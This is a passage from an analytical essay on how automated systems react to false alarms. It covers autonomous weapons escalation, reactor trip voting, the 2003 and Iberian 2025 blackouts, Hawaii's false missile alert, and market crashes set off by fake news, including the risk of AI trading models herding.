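Alerts don't always escalate, though. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised its worldwide alert, partly because Soviet airborne troops seemed to be preparing to intervene. Soviet leaders chose not to respond with a nuclear alert of their own, and the crisis eased. Bracken's mechanism therefore works only if leaders feel they must respond or if procedures trigger a response automatically.

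### The flash-war argument

In *Army of None*, Scharre warns of a "flash war" in which automated weapons on opposing sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, leaving leaders out of the early steps. The term is modeled on the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Neither side can test how its software will behave against the other's, because both keep their programs secret, so a small error or a warning shot could set off responses that neither side's designers foresaw. No authority above the warring states could halt the fighting the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

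The argument is strongest for weapons that are already close together, such as armed drones, ships' defences and air-defence batteries along a border. It is weaker for a whole war, because aircraft and troops take hours or days to move and a state can limit what its automated weapons may fire at without approval. People would usually get a chance to stop after the first exchange of fire, though by then they might have casualties and a false account of who started it.

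No flash war is publicly known to have happened. The closest case is a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., RAND, 2020), in which the speed of autonomous systems caused unintended escalation. One game with human players shows that experts find the sequence believable, but not how often it would occur.

### From one interception to an alliance at war

Suppose that a NATO member has put a border air-defence battery in automatic mode during a crisis. The battery classifies a Russian patrol aircraft in international airspace as an incoming missile. For NATO to end up at war by mistake, something like the following would have to happen.

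| Link in the chain | Is there a precedent? |
|---|---|
| The battery mistakes the aircraft for a missile | Yes. Patriot batteries did so twice in 2003 |
| It fires without a person approving the shot | Possibly, in the case of the F/A-18 |
| Russia thinks the attack was deliberate and raises its alert | In part. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness during a NATO exercise in 1983 |
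| Allies mistake copies of one report for confirmation and raise their own alerts | In part. Officials publicly blamed the wrong country after Przewodów, and the US alert of 1973 responded to Soviet preparations |
| Automated weapons on the two sides start firing at each other | None known |
| NATO treats the clash as an armed attack and joins the fighting | None known from a false alarm |

Once the battery has mistaken the aircraft for a missile, five more steps lead to war. If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the mistake would lead to war about 3% of the time. If each had an 80% chance, it would do so about 33% of the time. The 50% and 80% are invented, but the gap between the results shows why calm periods are a poor guide to the risk in a crisis. A crisis would raise several of these chances together, because it would make Russia more suspicious, NATO's crews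 more nervous and its leaders more willing to use automatic modes.

Even if Russia believed the other side had acted deliberately, it might still choose not to escalate. Many Iranians thought the United States had deliberately shot down their airliner in 1988, but Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later. A government may decide that it must avoid a wider war, whatever it thinks of the other side's explanation.

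There seems to be no documented case of a false alarm drawing allied governments into a widening fight with each other. The F-16's attack on the Patriot radar came closest to showing how one might begin, since each side had reason to fear the other's equipment. But both forces were under the same command, which could order them to stop.

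## What happens when reactors, grids and public alerts react to false alarms?

Automatic responses are least controversial in civilian industry. Every commercial power reactor has a protection system that can shut it down without an operator's approval, and few people object because a stopped reactor is nearly always safer than a running one. Power grids also disconnect equipment automatically, but the results are more mixed because disconnecting a power plant to protect it can make conditions worse for the plants still running.

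### How a reactor shuts itself down

Instruments in a reactor measure quantities such as its power and the pressure, temperature and level of its cooling water. Each measurement has several channels, each with its own sensor and circuit. A channel signals when its reading crosses a set limit, and if enough channels signal, a protective trip puts the control rods in the core within seconds. Like the electromagnets described earlier, the channels are usually fail-safe. A channel that loses power counts as a signal to trip, so a broken wire makes a shutdown more likely.

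This produces some unnecessary shutdowns. Designers accept them because, as the earlier threshold calculation showed, even an alarm that is almost certainly false can justify stopping a reactor. Operators follow a similar rule. On 26 February 2026, operators at an American reactor running at 1% power tripped it by hand, as their procedure required, because equipment outside the reactor had not responded as expected. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed the event as a non-emergency in its *Event Notification Report for February 27, 2026*.

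### Two votes out of four

Many reactors have four channels for each important measurement and trip when any two signal. Suppose the channels fail independently, each giving a false signal with probability p and failing to signal in a real emergency with probability q. An unnecessary trip requires at least two false signals, and there are six ways to pick two channels out of four, so its probability is about 6p². The system misses an emergency only if at least three channels fail, and there are four ways to pick three, so the probability of a miss is about 4q³.

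If p and q are both 1%, this arrangement compares with simpler ones as follows.

| Rule for tripping | Unnecessary trip | Failure to trip |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel signals | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels signals | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two channels signal | 0.01% | 2% |
| Any two of three signal | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any two of four signal | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

With two channels, designers have to choose which error to reduce, but with four they can reduce both. Compared with a single channel, two-out-of-four voting cuts unnecessary trips by a factor of about 17 and missed emergencies, the more dangerous error, by a factor of 2,500. Staff can also take one channel out of service for testing and still have two-out-of-three voting.

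Common-cause failure removes much of this gain. Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all four channels at once. Shared failures then have a probability of 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, so the system would miss about one emergency in 2,000 instead of one in 250,000. If 5% of false signals were also shared, unnecessary trips would nearly double. Adding a fifth channel of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared fault would disable it too. Engineers get more protection by measuring different quantities, because pressure sensors may detect an accident that water-level sensors miss.

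The 5% is invented, but shared weaknesses are easy to find. In May 2008 the operator of the Edwin I. Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia reported possible cracking in a wire clamp inside one model of relay, an electrically operated switch. The defect might have affected 96 components at the plant, according to a notice from the NRC (2008). If four channels relied on that relay model, they would be less independent than assumed in the calculation.

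### Missing data at Hatch

On 7 March 2008, a software update shut down one of Hatch's two reactors. An engineer had updated a computer on the plant's business network that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The update was meant to keep the data on the two systems the same, but when the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water reservoirs that cool the fuel, and shut the reactor down for 48 hours. *Cyber incident blamed for nuclear power plant shutdown* (Washington Post, 2008) based this account on a report filed with the NRC. The plant's owner told the newspaper that the emergency systems had worked as designed and that the reactor was never in danger.

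The owner's claim is plausible because a protection system that ignored missing data could also ignore a real loss of water that had damaged the gauges. The design mistake was letting an office computer change data that a control system relied on. Voting among sensors offers little protection against errors that enter after the sensors, as happened when test data reached NORAD's displays in 1979.

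An unnecessary trip still has drawbacks, some of which affect safety. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the radioactive material in it continues to decay. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces about 200 just after a shutdown, and more than 10 a day later. Pumps have to keep cooling the fuel, and because the plant no longer generates its own electricity, they need power from the grid or from emergency diesel generators.

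The backup equipment can fail too. In a notice about a special inspection at Hatch, the NRC explains that the condenser, which normally turns the plant's steam back into water, also gives operators extra ways to remove heat during a shutdown. If it fails, they may need backup systems. In a letter, the NRC traced another Hatch shutdown, in November 2008, to a failed power supply in a controller, and noted that the plant had replaced all of the timer cards for one unit's emergency diesels. A shutdown is safer only if this kind of equipment works, so there is reason to reduce needless trips even though each one is usually harmless.

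The other cost is lost electricity. A reactor like the one at Hatch supplies roughly 900 megawatts, so a 48-hour shutdown loses about 43,000 megawatt-hours, worth around $2 million at an illustrative $50 each. Other plants must immediately make up the difference. Grid operators therefore keep enough capacity in reserve to withstand the sudden loss of any one large element, a standard called N-1. This works well when one reactor trips by mistake, but much less well when one disconnection leads to another.

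### The relay that mistook an overload for a short circuit

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) covers the causes, which included a relay's false alarm.

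The relay protected the Sammis–Star line in Ohio. Relays of this type divide the voltage on a line by the current. In a short circuit, the voltage drops and the current surges, so the ratio falls sharply and the relay opens switches at the end of the line to isolate it. This relay also covered faults beyond the far end of its own line in case another relay failed, so it had to respond to a smaller fall in the ratio.

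Several other lines had already failed that afternoon, and Sammis–Star was carrying much of their power at a reduced voltage. If the current on a line doubles and the voltage drops by 10%, the ratio of voltage to current falls to 45% of its usual value, which can look like a distant short circuit. Sammis–Star had no short circuit, but the relay disconnected it at 16:05:57.

When the line tripped, its power moved to other lines and overloaded them in turn. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by the grid-reliability organisation NERC, calls the trip a "seminal event", after which failures spread beyond northeastern Ohio. Most of the blackout happened in about the next seven minutes.

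The relay operated as its settings required. The line was overloaded, so the danger was real, but the alarm was wrong about what kind of danger it was. A line can often carry too much current for some minutes before it overheats, and in that time operators could have relieved it by deliberately cutting off some customers in Ohio. They probably would not have done so, because the local utility's alarm software had failed earlier that afternoon and its staff did not understand how bad things were. That failure had also left the grid so vulnerable that a false alarm could do enormous damage.

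### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with high voltage. Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Many Spanish power plants were absorbing it, so the voltage rose whenever one of them disconnected.

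Shortly after noon, power and voltage began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed these oscillations by reducing exports and connecting more lines, which also raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage began to climb quickly. The following sequence comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, and Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the company that runs Spain's grid.

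| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapsed |

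The second wave of disconnections was about twice the size of the first, and the third was about 1.3 times the size of the second. If each megawatt lost causes another half megawatt to disconnect, the total loss is twice the first loss. At 0.9 megawatts, the total is ten times the first loss. At one megawatt or more, the cascade continues until something else stops it or nothing is left to disconnect. The ratios between waves are only a rough guide to this feedback, because the voltage was already rising for other reasons. But they fit the description by NESO, Britain's grid operator, in which each disconnection made the high voltage worse.

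More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the panel's findings.

### Did the plants disconnect too early?

Red Eléctrica calls the Granada disconnection incorrect because the voltage there was below 418 kilovolts at the time. Spanish rules allowed the main 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts and required generators to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives the voltage as 417.9 kilovolts, citing an earlier report by the European panel.

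The Granada equipment may still have measured a real overvoltage. The trip was on the lower-voltage side of a transformer linking local power plants to the main grid. Operators can adjust the voltage ratio between a transformer's two sides, and Red Eléctrica suspects that this one was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier. When the grid's voltage rose, the voltage on the plants' side could have exceeded its limit while the grid's side remained normal. If so, the relay correctly detected a local problem, but disconnecting the plants was the wrong response for the grid.

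The Badajoz trips are harder to judge. Red Eléctrica says the voltage there was within limits, but it had no high-speed measurements from the two substations concerned. Modern Power Systems gives a less certain figure of 435.4 kilovolts. At that voltage, an older plant would have been allowed to disconnect, while a newer one should have stayed connected.

Power Magazine reports that, across the whole event, the panel found some generators with overvoltage limits set below the levels the rules required. Some generators also disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips broke the requirements. The causes of most trips in the third wave were still unknown when the panel published its first report.

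Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the plants. According to Reuters' *Spain's grid operator disputes miscalculation in blackout report* (2025), a Spanish government report said the operator had helped cause the blackout by miscalculating the mix of power plants needed that day, which the operator disputed. But the Spanish government's *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico* describes some of the disconnections as apparently improper, and the panel independently found many faulty settings. The evidence that some plants tripped too early is therefore strong, but the evidence that early trips alone caused the blackout is much weaker. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including conventional plants that did not absorb enough reactive power and renewable plants that did not adjust theirs to the voltage.

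Even correct settings would have left little room for error in Spain, because the highest permitted operating voltage was the same as the level at which some plants could disconnect. Most of Europe keeps the same kind of grid at or below 420 kilovolts, which leaves a gap before generators start to disconnect.

EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that overvoltage had often disconnected generators and customers in Spain before the blackout. About an hour and a half beforehand, two railway transformers near Zaragoza tripped although the main grid's voltage was within limits. Red Eléctrica later called this a possible "prelude". The panel now wants grid operators to investigate unexpected trips routinely, since one that did no harm may happen again at a worse time.

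### What automation got wrong, and what people were too slow to do

As the grid lost generation, its frequency fell, and automatic systems cut off pumps and customers to bring demand back down towards supply. This is a standard defence, but cutting demand also raises voltage. Red Eléctrica concluded that these cuts spread the voltage problem, mainly to the north. According to Power Magazine, the defence systems worked as designed, but their designers had prepared for a shortage of generation rather than a cascade of overvoltage trips.

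People were too slow to stop the cascade. Spain's grid operators had to manually switch on shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power and are unrelated to nuclear reactors. About 58% of this capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the oscillations pushed the voltage down, and had no time to reconnect it. They had also asked for another gas plant to help control the voltage, but it needed 90 minutes to start. The panel recommends switching the coils automatically, which seems right and makes the blackout a poor argument against automation in general.

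Automatic disconnection also contained the damage. Disconnecting the lines to France kept the French grid from collapsing too, though there was a brief disturbance near the border. Protective trips may also have prevented damage to generators and transformers that would have taken months to replace. Spain's transmission grid was fully working again by about 4 a.m. the next day, which would have been much harder with broken equipment.

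ENTSO-E called this the first blackout of its kind in Europe. A second followed within three weeks, on 18 May, when another overvoltage separated North Macedonia's high-voltage grid from the lower-voltage network that supplies its customers and that entire network lost power, according to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026).

### A missile drill reaches the public

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent an alert to phones and broadcasters across the state, warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. There was no missile. A person had issued the alert by mistake, and software had distributed it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, investigated and published its *Preliminary Report* (2018) within three weeks.

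The agency's night shift had decided to hold a surprise drill as the day shift took over. The day supervisor misunderstood the plan and was not ready to oversee the drill. A night supervisor then telephoned the warning officers, pretending to be from the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recorded message. The recording included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "this is not a drill".

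One officer believed the threat was real, so he chose the live alert from a menu that also contained the test alert, and confirmed when the software asked whether he was sure. According to the FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the main human error was a failure to hear or understand that this was a test. The confirmation prompt could have caught a slip of the mouse, but it could not catch this error because the officer meant to send the alert.

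Other officers on duty understood that it was a drill, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills*. If the software had required two officers to agree, the false alert would probably have been stopped. Voting among a reactor's sensors works on the same principle and has the same weakness, which is that the votes may not be fully independent. In Hawaii, all the officers heard the same misleading recording.

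### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The agency realised its mistake within minutes. At 8:12 it cancelled the alert, which stopped the system from sending it to more phones but did not notify people who had already received it. The first public correction went out on social media at 8:20, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The agency did not send a correction through the alert system until 8:45.

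The agency had a ready-made message for a missile attack but none for a false alarm. According to Next TV's *FCC*, the FCC found that the agency also had no plan for correcting a false alarm. Staff had to decide which type of message to use, check with the federal emergency agency that they could use it, and then write it. They could easily have done all of this in advance.

A missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so a real attack would have been over before the official correction arrived. By then, many people had probably realized the alert was false. The delay mattered most in the first minutes, when people were deciding whether to leave their cars or how to reach their children.

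The alert may have done more lasting harm to trust. That day, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) acknowledged that false alarms can erode public confidence in warnings. But as with warnings for troops in the field, failing to warn of a real attack would do far more harm than a needless alert, so it makes sense to send warnings quickly if the agency can correct them just as quickly.

### Where automatic action is safest

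These cases suggest that an automatic response is safe only if the system has a known safe state and reaching that state does not shift the danger elsewhere.

| Automatic action | Effect on what it protects | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor trips | Makes it safer, as long as cooling continues | Removes power that the grid can usually replace |
| A relay disconnects an overloaded line | Protects the line | Pushes power onto other lines |
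| Plants disconnect at high voltage | Protects their equipment | Raises the voltage for other plants |
| Spain's lines to France disconnect | Protects the French grid | Ends French support for a grid that was already collapsing |
| Phones carry a missile alert | Helps people who can reach shelter | Overloads emergency phone lines and may weaken trust in later alerts |

The second condition is a matter of degree. A false alarm at one reactor is a local event, but four nuclear generators tripped within about a second as the Spanish grid collapsed. Each trip protected a plant, but together they cut supply to a grid already severely short of electricity. Reserves meant to cover the loss of one element are little use if many disconnect at once in response to the same condition. Identical settings on thousands of rooftop solar panels can therefore become a shared cause of failure, even if each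 setting is sensible for its own house. The tight coupling discussed earlier leaves people no time to intervene.

Whoever chooses the settings may also not bear the consequences of a mistake. A plant's owner has to pay for a burnt-out transformer, but a blackout affects everyone on the grid, so the owner has a reason to set the limit low and disconnect early. This may be why the panel urged regulators to back their rules with incentives and penalties. A better setting would keep the plant connected for as long as its equipment can actually tolerate.

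The closest missile forces can come to shutting down a reactor is holding fire, which is reasonably safe for a country whose submarines would survive an attack. But launching in response to a false alarm shifts the danger to the other country, whose own warning system would then detect real missiles.

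## How do false emergencies disrupt automated markets?

A trading program that sells on bad news protects its owner at other traders' expense, much as a power plant that disconnects puts more strain on the plants still running. If the news is false, a correction may come within minutes, but by then other programs may be selling simply because the price has fallen.

### From a headline to a fall in prices

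Some trading programs search headlines and social media posts for words such as "explosion" near the name of an important place, and can place an order in a fraction of a second. Others respond only to prices. Many investors also leave stop-loss orders with their brokers, which are instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level. A small fall can therefore trigger sales for people who have not heard the news.

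How far the price then falls depends on who is willing to buy. Often the buyers are market makers, firms that quote a price to buy at and a slightly higher price to sell at, and earn the difference. They lose money when the people selling to them know something they don't, so in a sudden fall they may offer worse prices, buy less or switch their programs off.

Suppose buyers are willing to buy 1,000 shares at each cent below the current price. An order to sell 10,000 shares would then lower the price by about ten cents. If nine-tenths of the buyers withdraw, the same order would lower it by about a dollar, which other programs may treat as a sign of very bad news.

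### The White House tweet, April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post "Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured", as KQED quotes it. By 1:10 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen from about 1,576 to nearly 1,563, according to Quartz's *Markets briefly crash after AP’s hacked Twitter account*, a drop of 0.8%. The Associated Press (2013) announced at 1:12 that the tweet was false. Share prices recovered within minutes, and The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013) records that the index ended the day up 1.04%. Oil prices and the yield on US government bonds also fell briefly and then recovered.

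Newsday (2013) reported that the whole fall and recovery took about five seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the other reports. The best-known figure, a loss of $136.5 billion, comes from Reuters. It is 0.93% of the index's total value of about $14.6 trillion, according to the International Business Times. Most shareholders did not sell, so nobody actually lost that sum. Those who sold near the bottom did lose money, and whoever bought from them gained.

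If Quartz's time is right, prices stopped falling about two minutes before the official correction. Traders may have noticed that no other news agency was reporting an explosion. Like an empty radar screen after a missile warning, the lack of other reports would have suggested a false alarm.

The fall in share prices was also not obviously a mistake. If a real attack that injured the president would lower prices by 5% (an invented figure), a fall of 0.8% would be about right if investors gave the report a 16% chance of being true. Acting on an alarm that is probably false can be sensible, as it can be with a reactor.

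### A fake explosion and a false reprieve

On 22 May 2023, a fabricated photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) calls the photo possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market, and reports that the S&P 500 fell about 0.3%. Snopes says only that the photo "may have" caused the dip.

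PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) includes a post in which a popular financial account claimed that the image had caused a $500 billion swing. That amount is too large for the measured fall of 0.3%. If 0.3% of the index were worth $500 billion, the whole index would have been worth about $167 trillion, several times its actual value. Also counting the rebound would halve the implied total, which would still be too high.

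The false report of 7 April 2025 was good news, and it moved prices much further. Shares had been falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. According to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025), someone apparently misread a comment by Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, to mean that the president might suspend most tariffs for 90 days. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) traces the claim from one post on X to an account with more than 850,000 followers, then to the television channel CNBC, and then to Reuters, which cited CNBC. The Journal reports that the S&P 500 rose nearly 6% in ten minutes, adding about $2.4 trillion to share values. The gain vanished when the White House denied the story.

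Rising prices helped spread the claim. CNBC mentioned it at about 10:14 while trying to explain why the market was moving, according to Market Index's *How a false X post triggered a brief trillion dollar rally*. Reuters then used the broadcast as a source for its headline, so the misreading had the backing of two respected news organisations, though neither had confirmed it.

PolitiFact reports that on 9 April Trump announced a real 90-day tariff delay for most countries. The S&P 500 rose about 9.5% that day. Anyone who had bought on the false report and held would have profited, which makes it harder to call the buyers foolish.

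| False report | Measured move in the S&P 500 | Time taken | Why people found it credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House explosions, 2013 | Down about 0.8% | About 3 minutes | It came from a major news agency's own account |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Down about 0.3% | A few minutes | Prominent accounts shared a photograph |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | Up nearly 6% | About 10 minutes | CNBC and Reuters repeated it |

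### Were programs responsible?

These price records do not identify who was trading. According to the Reuters story in the Daily Maverick, "some traders" blamed the 2013 fall on automatic electronic trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US share-trading regulator, began looking into the fall. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, asked whether programs that read the news had caused it. He noted that less than a year earlier the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted a very similar crash, set off by hackers' fake news and the bots that repeated it. For the 2025 rally, Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites the Wall Street Journal's claim that misleading headlines triggered high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and resell within moments.

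Programs probably played a part, given the speed of the moves. But a person could also read a tweet and sell within three minutes, and easily within ten. Some of the early buying in 2025 may have had another cause, because Dow Jones Market Data measured the rally from 10:08 and Wealth Professional puts the headline at around 10:10, though these times are approximate. Investigators would need trading records and interviews with the firms involved to settle the question.

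### The crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about European government debt, not false news, when the market crashed. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the crash.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. Officials identified the fund as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times account in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that also reprints the regulators' summary. The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and finished in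 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the fund more than five hours, using a mix of manual trading and programs that considered price and time.

High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so after building up about 3,300 contracts, they sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They also traded rapidly with one another, which raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

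The program's own sales could cause it to sell more. If every contract it sold led to ten trades in the next minute, the program would sell another 0.9 contracts in response. If every contract led to twelve trades, it would sell another 1.08, and its selling would keep growing without any outside cause.

Around 2:45 p.m., offers to buy E-Mini contracts fell below 1% of their level that morning, and the price dropped 1.7% in about 15 seconds. High-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

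At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate, but it interrupted the trading between fast programs and gave buyers time to place orders. The fund's program sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000, over the next six minutes while prices were rising. Its selling alone was therefore not enough to make the market crash, and the shortage of buyers seems to have mattered at least as much.

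### When the fall became the alarm

The pause did not protect individual shares. Many market makers' programs had stopped automatically after the sharp fall so that staff could check what was happening. Some staff suspected bad data, while others feared "a cataclysmic event of which they were not yet aware". No such event had occurred, so the price fall had become a false alarm.

Stopping was a fail-safe choice for each firm, but together the firms left investors' sell orders with few buyers. Some shares sold for a cent because the only remaining offers to buy were placeholder prices, which market makers post when they do not want to trade. Other shares sold for $100,000 each. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their earlier price. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, so someone who had sold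 at half the 2:40 price had to bear the loss.

The causes of the crash are still in dispute. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-Mini that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. His orders would be a further cause alongside those the regulators identified. They also suggest that the crash may have involved a false signal after all, in the orders rather than in the news.

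### China's trading halts

A trading halt can make a fall in share prices worse, as China's regulators learned in January 2016. Their new system paused share trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index fell 5% on 4 January, the system's first day. When trading resumed after the pause, the fall reached 7% in seven minutes, and a broker said "investors rushed to the door", according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016).

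Three days later the market hit the second limit after 14 minutes of trading, as the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016) reports. The regulators suspended the system that evening. They said it had amplified volatility, according to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute.

Rushing to sell before a halt makes sense for each trader. Suppose an investor thinks there is an even chance that the market will close for the day and that prices will then drop another 4% before she can sell. Selling now saves her 2% on average. If enough people reason this way, their sales push the market to the limit and trigger the halt they feared.

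The evidence that investors rushed to sell before China's circuit breaker could lock them in is good but not conclusive. Investors had other reasons to sell, including the approaching end of a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders. BOFIT also cites observers who thought China's limits were too low, since the same system would have stopped trading 20 times in the summer of 2015. In the United States, market-wide halts come at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last closes the market for the day, according to World Finance's *China scraps its circuit breaker mechanism*. After a first halt, the US market therefore has to fall much further than China's did before investors are shut out for the day.

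The five-second pause in 2010 was too short to give traders much to fear. But a short pause helps only if the problem is a temporary shortage of buyers. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the US regulators thought five seconds had worked well in 2010 but could be too short after a big news event. In 2013 the official correction came five minutes after the tweet, so a five-second pause would have ended long before it.

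The market-wide American limits would not have helped with any of the three false reports either. The falls of 2013 and 2023 were far too small to reach the 7% threshold, and the limits do not apply to rises, such as the one in 2025.

### Would AI traders make the same mistake together?

If traders come to rely on the same AI models, a false report could mislead many of them at once. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, warned in 2024 that "common AI models and data sources" (quoted in Investment Executive) could make trading more correlated and amplify stress.

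Suppose 100 firms use different programs, and each independently has a 5% chance of selling on a particular false headline. On average, five will sell, and the chance that 20 or more will is about one in ten million. If all 100 use the same model and get the same answer from it, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that they will all sell together, and there may be nobody left to buy. Common-cause failures like this also weaken warning sensors.

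Sharing a model could also help if the model is better at spotting fakes. A program could check within seconds whether other news agencies were reporting an explosion at the White House. If none were, 100 firms using that program would have little reason to sell. The danger of a common model therefore depends on how often it is wrong and whether its errors come when the market is already short of buyers.

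Officials had not reported a crash of this kind by the summer of 2026. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would endanger the whole system. She expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". The Bank's Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). The Bank is also working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI trading agents would herd, which suggests that there is little direct evidence.

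Breeden wrote that news about AI contributed to falls in software shares early in 2026 because investors thought AI might ruin some companies' businesses. That judgment about AI's effect on software firms is not evidence that AI traders behave alike.

The Bank was considering stronger measures by 30 June, when Breeden gave her speech *Agents of change*. Euronext reports that these measures included "kill switches" to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A Cambridge survey had found that 52% of finance firms used agentic AI. Breeden said that in trading they mostly used it for lower-risk operational tasks, so that figure is a poor guide to how many AI agents could sell on a false headline.

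At the same forum, Adrian (2026), an economist who has headed the International Monetary Fund's work on capital markets, warned that AI could bring fast automated trading to assets that have fewer buyers and often trade outside exchanges. Halts and kill switches may work less well there, because no single exchange can stop all the trading. The 2010 crash supports his concern, since pausing one futures contract did not prevent trouble in individual shares.

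The agreement among these institutions is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because Andrew Bailey both governs the Bank of England and chairs the FSB, so the two bodies' warnings are not independent. None of the institutions has published a measurement showing that AI has already made trading more correlated. Their concern seems reasonable, but it rests mostly on theory and on older crashes involving much simpler programs.

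### When the disruption outlasts the correction

In 2013, 2023 and 2025, the correction removed the reason for the trades, because the White House and the Pentagon were intact and the tariffs had not changed. A false military alert or an unnecessary infrastructure shutdown could cause disruption that continues after the correction. Airlines might divert flights, tankers might turn back, and a plant that shut down could take days to restart. Traders would then have good reason not to return prices fully to their earlier levels.

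Borrowing can also make the losses last. A fund that has borrowed $19 for every dollar of its own loses 16% of its capital when its assets fall 0.8%. Its lenders may then demand more collateral, which could force it to sell assets, and those sales stand even if the alarm turns out to be false. In a letter to G20 finance ministers dated 31 August 2026, Bailey warned of growing leverage in financial markets alongside the risks from AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026).

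Parts of this chain of events have happened separately. False reports have moved prices, and trading programs deepened the 2010 market fall. A software update needlessly shut down a reactor at Hatch. Real wartime damage and supply disruption raised energy prices sharply in 2026, and the Bank of England said in July that energy and interest-rate markets "have remained volatile", as Sky News' *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

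There seems to be no documented case of a false military alert or needless shutdown causing a physical disruption that kept markets down after the correction. Hawaii's false missile alert might have tested part of this sequence, but it came on a Saturday, when American stock exchanges were closed. The claim that a physical disruption would keep markets down is therefore an inference. It is fairly safe to infer that markets would fall, because lost output is worth something, but not by how much. Investors would hardly notice a two-day outage at one reactor, whereas a closed shipping strait could move prices around the world.

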